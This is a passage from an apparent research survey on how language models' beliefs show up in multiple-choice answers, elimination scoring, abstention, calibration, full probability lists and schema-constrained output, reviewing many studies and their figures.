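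In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses. They then asked the model about each option separately. On the MMLU questions that passed this filter, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right answers but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97.2% and 41.7%. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose it 60.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 22.6%.

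The results were similar on medical exam questions, where the two models chose "none of the above" 60.1% and 24.9% of the time. Giving GPT-4o examples in which that was the right answer raised its rate to 67.5%. It still chose a wrong medical answer about a third of the time, on questions it had answered correctly in every order of the options when the right answer was available.

Wang and colleagues propose that models pick the option that seems least incorrect, without regarding the others as wrong. That resembles the leaning belief, in which Neptune is the favorite but no planet is ruled out. The true/false results fit this idea, but a habit of saying yes would also produce them. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found such habits in many newer models. They asked 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, about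 simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and turned off reasoning where they could. Most models favored yes or no regardless of the question. Only nine were right more than half the time both on questions where the answer was yes and on those where it was no. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B accepted 58.3% of wrong options and 97.2% of right ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent, but it is hard to say how many of the wrong options it really believed.

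Wang and colleagues' other evidence has similar problems. When models accepted both the right option and the most tempting wrong one, their confidence in the wrong option was 83.6% to 99.4% of their confidence in the right one. But the average for wrong options included only those the model had accepted, which explains some of this closeness. Wang and colleagues also asked models to select every option they thought correct on MMLU questions they had previously got wrong. GPT-4o included the right answer 89.9% of the time and its earlier mistake 90.8%. This looks like a disjunctive belief that a single-letter answer could not express, though a model that selects nearly every option would also score high on both measures.

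### Replacing the right answer in 28 models

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* is a more careful version of the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. Replacing an option can ruin a question. One MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and offers zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus. Without "fetus", the right answer, "embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* therefore used GPT-4o to select questions that would survive the change. In a sample of 200, human judgements agreed with the model's 72.4% of the time, so the filter probably let through a fair number of bad questions. (The paper also gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this sample. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and can never exceed the raw agreement, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

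The researchers tested each of the 28 models on three versions of the questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning each time. The first version was the original. In the second, "none of the above" replaced the right answer, and in the third, that option replaced a wrong answer.

| Accuracy | Original | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
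| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

When "none of the above" was the right answer, models lost 39 points on average, and DeepSeek-V3, which did best, still lost 25. Using the phrase as a wrong option barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered accuracy for all 28, by 6.4 points on average. If a model simply avoided the phrase, its accuracy should rise, because it would have one fewer wrong option to choose from. The models must therefore have chosen "none of the above" fairly often when it was wrong, so avoidance cannot fully explain why they failed to choose it when it was right.

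Students find these questions harder too. The paper cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average exam score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. This drop of about 20 points is half the models' average drop, though the exams and questions were different. Some loss of accuracy is therefore normal for people who know the material and does not by itself show a weakness specific to language models.

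The drop was also much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the body gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. The paper plausibly explains that a model can work out a sum, see that its result is missing and reject the whole list. In business ethics it has to compare the options, and it may only be able to compare them with each other. If so, models reject the options in mathematics because they already know the answer, and the results are weaker evidence about whether models can rule options out when they don't know it.

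To test whether training could fix the problem, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, training it further on pairs of right and wrong replies to questions with and without "none of the above". The model's accuracy when "none of the above" was right was 0.577, compared with 0.285 for a version trained only on ordinary questions. But its accuracy was lower when "none of the above" was wrong, at 0.547 compared with 0.641.

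Whether that is an improvement depends on how often "none of the above" is right. If it replaces one of four options at random, it is right a quarter of the time, and the expected accuracies are

0.25 × 0.285 + 0.75 × 0.641 = 0.552 before training, and

0.25 × 0.577 + 0.75 × 0.547 = 0.555 after it.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 0.182 to 0.389 when "none of the above" was correct and fell from 0.390 to 0.300 when one of the listed options was correct. If "none of the above" is correct for a quarter of the questions, overall accuracy falls slightly, from 0.338 to 0.322. Training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to answer "none of the above", without making it much better at distinguishing when that answer is correct.

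### Elimination scoring in 31 models

A "none of the above" option lets a model reject all the listed answers, but not just some of them. Elimination scoring also allows partial answers, such as "not Mars and not Venus". *Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models with elimination scoring, as well as with negative marking, confidence-based marking, probabilities for every option and answering until correct. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate subjects and has up to ten options per question. Each prompt explained the scoring rule, so the models could in principle adapt their replies to it.

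On ARC, elimination scoring changed the ranking of the models more than any other scheme did. Its rank correlation with number-right scoring, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was 0.80 for both versions of elimination. Just rephrasing the number-right instructions gave 0.93, about the same as negative marking (0.94) and confidence-based marking (0.95). Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place when it gave a letter and came 18th under elimination without a penalty. Small differences in score could move a model many places, because 23 of the models scored above 0.95 with a letter. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also fell, from 0.981 to 0.904.

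A model can always match its number-right score under elimination scoring by eliminating every option except the one it would have chosen. If it scores lower, it has eliminated too few wrong options or has eliminated the right one. On MMLU, 30 of the 31 models scored lower under elimination scoring, and the other, Kimi-K2 Thinking, gained 0.2 points.

On SuperGPQA, 20 models scored higher when eliminating options than when picking a letter, but elimination without a penalty rewards guessing. Someone who knows nothing about a question with ten options can remove five at random and expect a score of 0.28, against 0.10 for picking a letter. The scheme with a penalty removes this reward, and it should be compared with negative marking, which is a special case of the same rule. *Check The Scoreboard* reports the scores needed for this comparison, and the table gives them for seven of the models.

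| Model | MMLU, letter or abstain | MMLU, elimination | SuperGPQA, letter or abstain | SuperGPQA, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.920 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.910 | 0.885 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.819 | 0.673 | 0.432 | 0.495 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.878 | 0.805 | 0.384 | 0.410 |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 0.871 | 0.815 | 0.498 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.516 | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
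| Command R7B | 0.511 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

All scores include penalties for mistakes.

On SuperGPQA, 17 of the 31 models did better by eliminating options, eight of them by more than five points. On MMLU, only Gemini 3 Pro did. This pattern makes sense if models can sometimes rule out options without being able to identify the answer, because elimination can earn them marks for partial knowledge that a single letter cannot express. When a model can identify the answer, as it usually can on MMLU, elimination only adds chances for error.

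The gains may have other causes. The typical reply on SuperGPQA was about a quarter longer under elimination than under negative marking, so the models may have reasoned more. But replies were even longer under number-right scoring, which has no penalty for mistakes, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored lower there (0.673 and 0.427) than under elimination. Gemini 3 Pro's gain was the largest but is less convincing. When answering with a letter, it scored far below Gemini 3 Flash on SuperGPQA (0.469 against 0.673), but it came close when both gave probabilities, so something other than knowledge may have lowered its letter score. Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

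The models that eliminated least were mostly from the Llama 3.1 family. Llama 3.1 70B removed the smallest share of options on both ARC and MMLU, and the 8B version came 29th out of 31 on both. *Check The Scoreboard* describes this as hesitation, but the 70B model may have had trouble with the answer format. It scored 0.885 on ARC and 0.754 on MMLU when it answered with a letter, but only 0.142 on both under elimination without a penalty, and 0 or nearly 0 when it had to give probabilities. A model that knew so many answers would hardly score zero on its probabilities unless it often failed to produce them in a usable form. Under negative marking, Command R+ abstained more often than any other model on all three benchmarks, while GPT models rarely abstained.

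Models also contradicted themselves by choosing an option in one test and eliminating it in the other. Larger models and those that reason before answering generally did so less often than smaller or non-reasoning models in the same family, though some strong models were exceptions on ARC and SuperGPQA. A contradiction does not always mean that a belief is confused, since someone who knows nothing about Triton might guess "Neptune" and later eliminate it at random. Contradictions are better evidence of confusion when a model is confident in its answer, but the weaker models that produced most of them were also more likely to be guessing.

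Answering until correct tests something simpler, because the prompt identifies the model's earlier wrong answers and the model doesn't have to work out that they are wrong. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 readily changed their answers after this feedback. On ARC, GPT-5 Nano did so least readily of all the models, even though it had scored 0.956 when answering with a letter.

### Adding a way to opt out

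Giving models an option such as "unknown" may keep them from asserting things they don't believe, but it can also keep them from giving answers they would have gotten right.

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from short stories in which a character believes something, encounters a clue and may or may not have reason to change their mind. In one story, Noor thinks a pitcher contains oat milk and then sees a carton of almond milk nearby. The carton is suggestive, but it doesn't show what is in the pitcher, so the expected answer is that Noor's belief stays the same. A small side experiment varied the wording of the question and the number of replies. The original wording asked whether the event caused the character to change their belief, and a more neutral wording asked which option best described whether the belief had changed. Each wording was tested with two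 replies and with a third added, which said there was not enough information to tell.

Four models each answered 90 questions in all four conditions. A third of the questions had a clue that justified a change of belief, a third had a weak clue like the carton, and a third had an irrelevant clue. With the original wording, adding the third reply reduced wrong judgements of change on the weak clues from 41.7% to 35.0%, which is 8 fewer mistakes in 120 replies. It also reduced correct judgements of change on the strong clues from 76.7% to 59.2%, which is 21 fewer correct answers in 120 replies.

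The underlying problem remained even with both the neutral wording and the extra reply. Models still judged that a weak clue had changed the character's mind 19.2 percentage points more often than an irrelevant one (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 29.2). The experiment is small, and it tests judgments about a character's beliefs, not the model's own beliefs. But it varied wording and reply options separately, which most other studies in this area do not.

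The effect of adding an "Unknown" option also depends on the type of question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added one to two sets of true/false logic problems and to two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and the medical exam MedQA. On the logic problems, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, often on questions they had previously answered correctly. On ARC and MedQA, almost nothing changed. Relabelling the true/false replies as A, B and C made little difference for most models, so the letter labels do not explain why the multiple-choice results differed.

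The models had already answered 82.8% to 97.1% of the MedQA questions correctly, so they had little reason to choose "Unknown". Their stability on these questions does not show that they could have recognised a list with no right answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did so on only 60% of the medical questions, even though it had known the right answer to every one.

### Missing belief, biased wording or a bad question

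When a model picks Uranus over "none of the above", its wrong answer doesn't show whether it thinks Triton could orbit Uranus or is biased against the phrase or against rejecting a whole list. On some questions, the option marked wrong may also be a defensible answer.

The wording of the rejection option clearly has some effect on how often models choose it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. GPT-3.5 chose that option 16.67% of the time when it read "Something else" and 32.33% of the time when it read "None of the above". With eleven options, the rates were 11.33% and 12.00%. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* tried four phrases on three models. GPT-4o mini got 37.6% right with "Answer not found" and 49.4% with a phrase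 saying that no option was correct. Better wording can therefore help a good deal, but even the best phrase in these tests left more than half of the questions wrong.

More recent studies have found very different results with the option "none of the above". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. Removing the right answer hardly reduced the models' confidence in their choice, and most of the time they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero, which could reflect a strong bias against the phrase. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), by contrast, found that Jev and other decision models, which distribute probability over a list of choices, often used the phrase correctly. They selected it 93% to 100% of the time when every other choice came from an unrelated question. When the other choices were a question's own wrong options, they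 selected it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but only 7% to 37% of the time on ECtHR, a dataset of cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

A fixed bias against the phrase cannot explain a range from 7% to 100%. The models could reject obviously out-of-place choices, and could usually reject the tempting ones on HotpotQA too. They may have failed on the legal cases because they did not know which choices were wrong. But it is often arguable whether a state violated a particular right, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable ones that the court did not endorse. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

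To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test the same model on the same question in several ways. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Judging each option alone | Rewording "none of the above" | Checking the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the exclusion | It accepts a wrong option | It still fails | Experts find no second right answer |
| The wording puts it off | It rejects every wrong option | It succeeds with some versions | Experts find no second right answer |
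| The question is flawed | It accepts the defensible option | It still fails | Experts accept that option too |

Bad questions have to be removed first, because they look like a missing exclusion in the other two tests. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) screens for them by showing another model the candidate answers, telling it which one is meant to be right and asking whether any of the others is also fully correct. In one version of the paper's main test, the list has three options and no printed "none of the above", and an instruction tells the model to write "none" if the right answer is missing. Comparing this version with one that prints the option would show how much the printed option itself matters. The experimenter should also move the printed option around the list, as *When No Answer Is Correct* did for one of its models, in case its position makes a difference.

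Judging options one at a time requires equal care, because Hasan and colleagues found that models can lean toward answering yes or toward answering no. Half the questions should ask whether an answer is correct and half whether it is incorrect. "Not correct" is a poor substitute for "incorrect". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 20.8% on their questions that used "not correct", compared with 78.1% on matching questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid". One likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree.

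Wang and colleagues ran the published experiment closest to this design. They used questions the model could already answer, tested every option separately and then offered "none of the above". They also replaced the right answer with meaningless text and told models that they could reply "no answer". On MMLU, GPT-4o gave that reply 59.5% of the time, and it chose "none of the above" at nearly the same rate, 60.3%. The printed phrase "none of the above" therefore does not seem to have been the main obstacle, at least for that model.

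GPT-4o rejected 73.0% of the wrong options when it saw them separately. It therefore rejected all three wrong options on between 19% of the questions, if its mistakes were spread over as many questions as possible, and 73%, if they fell on the same questions. Its 60.3% for "none of the above" lies between these figures. If the true figure is 19%, GPT-4o often chose "none of the above" without having rejected every option separately. If it is 73%, GPT-4o rejected all the wrong options on at least an eighth of the questions and then chose one of them anyway. A question-by-question comparison of its replies would show how often it did either, but that comparison is missing.

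## What a confidence score measures when the answer is forced

A confidence score adds to a single-letter answer by showing how sure the model is of it. But even when the model is perfectly calibrated, the score doesn't show which options the model had ruled out.

### Perfect calibration without the belief

In a hypothetical test, two models each answer 600 four-option questions, with the options lettered so that the model's choice is always A. One model always assigns 50% to A and 50% to B (the pair belief). The other always assigns 50% to A and divides the rest equally among B, C and D (the leaning belief). Both models' probabilities are accurate, so A is correct on 300 questions for each. On the remaining 300, the correct answer is always B for the pair-belief model, while B, C and D are each correct on 100 for the leaning-belief model.

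Both models get 300 of their 600 answers right and state a confidence of 0.5 for every answer. All of a model's answers therefore fall in the same bin, and its calibration error is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. The narrow Brier score, which compares confidence with correctness, is 0.5² = 0.25 for each model, because the confidence is off by 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong. No other statistic based on these figures could distinguish the models, since their figures are identical.

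Brier's original score does tell them apart, but it needs all four probabilities. The pair-belief model loses (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5 on every question. The leaning-belief model loses

(1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3 when A is correct, and

(1/2)² + (5/6)² + 2 × (1/6)² = 1 when another option is,

which averages 0.67.

The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the answer. Suppose a car has one of four possible faults, and a mechanic can test for one at a time. The mechanic needs only one test with advice from the pair-belief model, because if the fault isn't A it must be B, but needs 1.83 tests on average with advice from the leaning-belief model. The mechanic can't tell from "A, 50% confident" which situation applies.

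Top-answer calibration can also hide mistakes. Suppose a third model assigns the pair belief's probabilities on every question, but the correct answers are distributed as they were for the leaning-belief model. On 200 of the 600 questions, it gives the correct answer a probability of zero and loses 1.5. Its calibration error is still zero, but its average loss is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.75 it would get by giving every option a probability of 1/4.

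| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier, top answer only | Brier, all four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair belief, accurate | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Leaning belief, accurate | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Pair belief, false exclusions | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The third model would fail a test of class-wise calibration, which checks every option separately. The other two would still get a perfect result, because calibration measures whether probabilities are accurate, not how much they rule out. Good calibration on lettered answers also doesn't guarantee that a model can reliably reject them, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they added a "none of the above" option. If a model could answer "A or B", researchers could check how often such sets contain the correct answer, which they can't do with a percentage attached to one letter.

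### Confidence after "I don't know"

Letting models abstain creates another problem, because it can be unclear what the confidence score refers to. If a model replies "I don't know" and then reports 95% confidence, the score may be its confidence that it doesn't know, or its confidence in an answer it didn't give. The model may also have produced a number only because the prompt asked for one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,000 questions they had written so that the models would have little or no chance of knowing the answers. The questions concerned invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and values deleted from a document in the prompt. After each answer, they used a separate prompt to ask the model for its confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions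 to report 0 if it had given no factual answer.

Models often did not follow the instruction to report zero confidence when they abstained. Depending on the model, between 6.9% and 79.6% of abstentions came with a zero, with a median of 35.6%. When they gave another value, eleven models mostly reported exactly 1, apparently as a kind of flag, on a scale that Şenol and colleagues had converted to run from 0 to 1. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly express confidence in the decision to abstain.

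Şenol and colleagues left abstentions out of their calibration measure because an abstention contains no answer to check the confidence against. Their overall score also already gave credit for abstaining, so including abstentions in the calibration measure would have counted the same behaviour twice. An earlier version of their software pooled all the confidence figures, and they warn against comparing its results with the new ones.

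Calibration error can depend heavily on how the researcher treats abstentions. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, then abstains on the other 60 and reports 97% confidence each time. The calibration error on its answers alone is zero. Including the abstentions raises the error to 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.58 if they count as wrong, or 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.02 if they count as correct decisions to abstain.

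Leaving abstentions out is the better choice, but each model's calibration score then covers only the questions it answered. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the 3,000 questions, so its score is based on roughly 400 answers. GPT-4o mini did so on 27.5%, leaving about 2,200. The score also depends on the mix of questions, because no definite answer could be right for invented entities and deleted values. The calibration error on those questions is just the model's average confidence.

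*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends scoring confidence only on the answers a model commits to, using a strictly proper rule, and reporting the abstention rate next to the result. Its example is two models with 85% accuracy, one of which abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. Reporting both numbers shows that difference, but not what a model knew when it abstained. The calibration figures leave out a contestant who says "I don't know", whether they had narrowed Triton's planet down to Neptune or Uranus or had never heard of Triton.

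Asking the model again can recover some of this information. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a model abstain and then required a best guess with its own confidence score, so the score again referred to an answer. The guesses also show whether the model abstained on questions it would have got wrong. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of questions when told it could say "I don't know". It withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones.

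Zong and colleagues then tried a prompt that asked for confidence, stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added a few principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It abstained on 64% of the questions it had gotten wrong when forced to answer, and on 19% of the questions it had gotten right. The forced guess helps judge abstentions, but as a single answer it cannot distinguish the pair belief from the leaning belief.

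### Whether abstaining means low confidence

An abstention would be more informative if it reliably meant that the model's confidence was below a known level. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose making that level known by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. In one version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. The expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right, so the model should answer when p is above t. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer if abstaining scores 0, and a reward of 0.9 the same as a penalty of 9.

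Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as t rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, each scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models that a wrong answer would lose λ points, a right answer would gain 1 and an abstention would score 0. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, neither the models' stated confidence nor their abstention rate changed much.

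GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions. With penalties of 10 or more, it should have abstained on nearly every question, but its choices matched the best policy only 19% of the time. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, its normalised score rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

All ten models in that comparison improved when software decided for them whether to answer, so their stated confidence scores contained information that the models did not use when making that decision themselves. All ten still scored below the zero that a model gets for never answering. The confidence scores were also much too high, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

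The wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the confidence threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a stricter threshold should make models abstain more.

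Without the "I abstain" line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, which makes no sense if its belief stayed the same. Poor estimates of confidence may not be the only cause. When Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, the threshold still had little effect on whether they gave it. Adding the line did not make eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, much more responsive to the threshold. Moon did not test frontier models.

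Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain and measured the models' confidence, then repeated the questions with that option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

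They also showed that the link between confidence and abstention is causal in Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern in the model's activations that separates high confidence from low, and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence.

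These results are more compatible with the others than they seem, because confidence can influence abstention even when a model doesn't follow a stated threshold accurately. GPT-4o abstained more as Kumaran and colleagues raised the threshold, but when it was 80% confident, it still abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where the instruction called for an answer. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

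Their work also shows that the time of measurement matters. When GPT-4o's prompt included a threshold instruction, the probability it gave to its best answer largely reflected its decision to answer or abstain. An evaluator who wants to measure the belief behind that decision should therefore do so before offering the option to abstain. The method matters too, since the confidence these models stated in words correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence calculated from their answer probabilities. Both helped predict abstention, so neither is just a noisy version of the other.

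Even a model that followed thresholds perfectly would start to abstain at the same point whether it held the pair belief or the leaning belief, and so would the quiz contestants under negative marking.

### Asking for every probability

The obvious remedy is to ask for the whole distribution. In the Triton quiz, that means four numbers, which can express all three running examples. Asking for the whole distribution gets harder when there are many candidates and the list keeps changing.

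*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* tested this in Regent Chess, a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another of their pieces. The piece with this status is the Regent, and capturing it wins the game. A model playing against a simple chess program had to assign each of the opponent's remaining pieces a probability of being the Regent. Because the game software tracked the true Regent, researchers could score these probabilities exactly.

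In the simplest format, the model had to name a few candidates and give a single probability, called OTHER, for all the rest. The study compared this format with a full list at the same positions. A well-formed full list had to include every opposing piece still in play and no others, with probabilities that added up to 1 within a small tolerance. Over 334 positions from the early part of 24 games, 90.4% of the replies with OTHER were well formed, compared with 24.6% of the full lists.

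Across all stages of the games, 369 full lists failed the check, but software could read all of them, so the data format was not the problem. The model had usually lost track of which candidates were in play. It named one that was not in play in 182 lists and omitted one that was in 172. In the other 15, the probabilities had the wrong total. A printed multiple-choice question would not cause the model to lose track of the options, because they are in the prompt.

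The next version therefore listed the pieces and asked for a probability for each, in the order listed. Many more replies were well formed, but reordering the list changed the probabilities. In each of three positions where the comparison was informative, replies varied 2 to 15 times as much between different orders as between repeats of the same order. The test is small, but the order carries no information about the Regent, so it should have made no difference.

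One possible cause was that the model matched numbers to the wrong pieces, so a third version labeled each probability with the name of its piece. Well-formed replies were 22 percentage points more common than with the OTHER format at the same positions. But the average distance between replies to differently ordered lists was still 0.18. Reordering therefore shifted about 18 percentage points of probability from some pieces to others, enough to make a piece look ruled out in one reply and quite possible in the next. This estimate comes from the 49 of 85 positions where all four replies were well formed, and the others might have given a different result.

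The study went back to named candidates plus OTHER. This format's weakness is that the true Regent may be among the pieces the model did not name. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left the true Regent unnamed in 42% and 55% of positions in two earlier sets of games, and in 23% and 31% after the study rebuilt its test setup. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in between 1.1% and 1.5% of positions. These later models also named more pieces, averaging more than eight, compared with about three to four and a half for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

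The study's main score covers only the pieces the model names, and compares the model with a guesser who gives every piece the same probability, which is 6.25% when 16 pieces are left. A model that names one piece at 5% and puts the other 95% on OTHER beats this guesser whenever the named piece is not the Regent, although its answer gives almost no information about where the Regent is. The study also reports a second score that includes OTHER and penalises omissions, but that score cannot show whether the model had ruled out an unnamed piece or never considered it.

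The evidence against full lists comes from only one author, one game and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The choice between formats was also made without checking whether the probabilities were accurate, so the study shows that full lists were harder to obtain in a stable form, but not that they contained worse beliefs.

### Why yes/no events are easier

Smolin and Wilder report much more favorable results for stated probabilities. They inferred a single belief from a model's replies to 16 prompts about the same case. One of those replies was a plain numerical probability. To test how well it could stand in for the rest, they used it to predict each of the other 15 replies and compared those predictions with ones based on all the remaining replies together.

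In the best models, the single number retained over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the replies together. For example, if all the replies gave a concordance of 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, the number alone would give more than 0.86. Evaluators can therefore learn most of what such a model believes about a yes/no event by asking one question. For weaker models, the number was a considerably worse summary.

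Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently. Smolin and Wilder gave every model three versions of the same decision, in separate prompts. In the first, they told the model to act if an event was more than one third likely. In the second, they told it that a miss would be penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, and in the third, they offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one. Maximising the expected score requires the same choice in all three, but weaker models used different cut-offs and often required a higher probability before betting. The strongest model showed almost no difference between the versions.

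A stated probability also depends on the run of the model that produced it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. A single probability may therefore reflect what the model believes after reasoning through a case once, when another attempt would lead it to a different belief.

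All of these events had only two outcomes, which removes the difficulties described above. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" must have 0.3, so one number is the whole distribution. Brier's original score is then exactly twice the narrow one:

(c − z)² + ((1 − c) − (1 − z))² = 2(c − z)²,

where c is the confidence in the answer and z is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two models with the same confidence in the same answer cannot differ in how they divide the rest, because only one other outcome is left. There is also no list of candidates to keep track of. With four options, a full distribution takes three numbers, and with 16 chess pieces it takes 15.

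Researchers could use this strength on longer lists by asking a yes/no question about each candidate. In their werewolf games, Smolin and Wilder asked whether one particular player was the werewolf, but a researcher could ask about every player in turn. If a game has exactly one werewolf, the probabilities should add up to 1. A model that leans towards "yes", as many did in the experiments by Hasan and colleagues, would give a total that is too high. In Regent Chess, the same method would take up to 16 questions per position, but it would avoid both the missing pieces and the effect of list order.

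The two studies mostly tested different models, so the number of outcomes may not be the only reason their results differ so much. GPT-5.6 Terra, which was tested in both, was among the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study. In Regent Chess, it named 8.3 pieces on average and left the true Regent in OTHER in only 1.8% of positions. It can evidently spread its probability over many candidates, but the Regent Chess study did not require a full list.

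## Experiments with required fields and tool calls

Researchers running a benchmark can question a model again or change the format. But a lot of model output goes straight into other software. A program that sorts posts by the mood of their replies needs a value in its mood field, and it will usually act on that value whatever the model believed.

### How a schema reaches the model

One post in Usman's *PhantomFill* has 12,400 likes and 870 hidden replies. A developer might write a schema with one required field, "sentiment", an enum that accepts "positive", "negative" or "mixed". The honest answer is that the post doesn't show how people reacted, but the field can't express that.

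The developer can put the schema in the prompt and ask for a reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The model can still write something else, so the developer's software checks each reply and usually tries again if the check fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), the software sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models failed the check on 1,126 of 3,997 attempts, most often because they had wrapped the JSON in formatting marks. A model that answered "I can't see any replies" would fail the same check. It would then learn only that its reply was invalid, which might lead an honest model to invent a value, though Verma did not test this.

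Constrained decoding keeps the model from leaving the format at all. Suppose the model has written everything up to the value of "sentiment" and would continue with "insufficient" 90% of the time, "mixed" 6%, "positive" 3% and "negative" 1%. The software blocks "insufficient" and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1:

0.06/0.10 = 60% for "mixed", 0.03/0.10 = 30% for "positive" and 0.01/0.10 = 10% for "negative".

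The program will most likely receive "mixed". A confidence score calculated from the new probabilities would be 60%, ten times the probability the model originally gave "mixed".

Vendors can combine the two methods. Anthropic adds an explanation of the format to the prompt and also compiles the schema into a grammar, the set of rules that determines which tokens to block.

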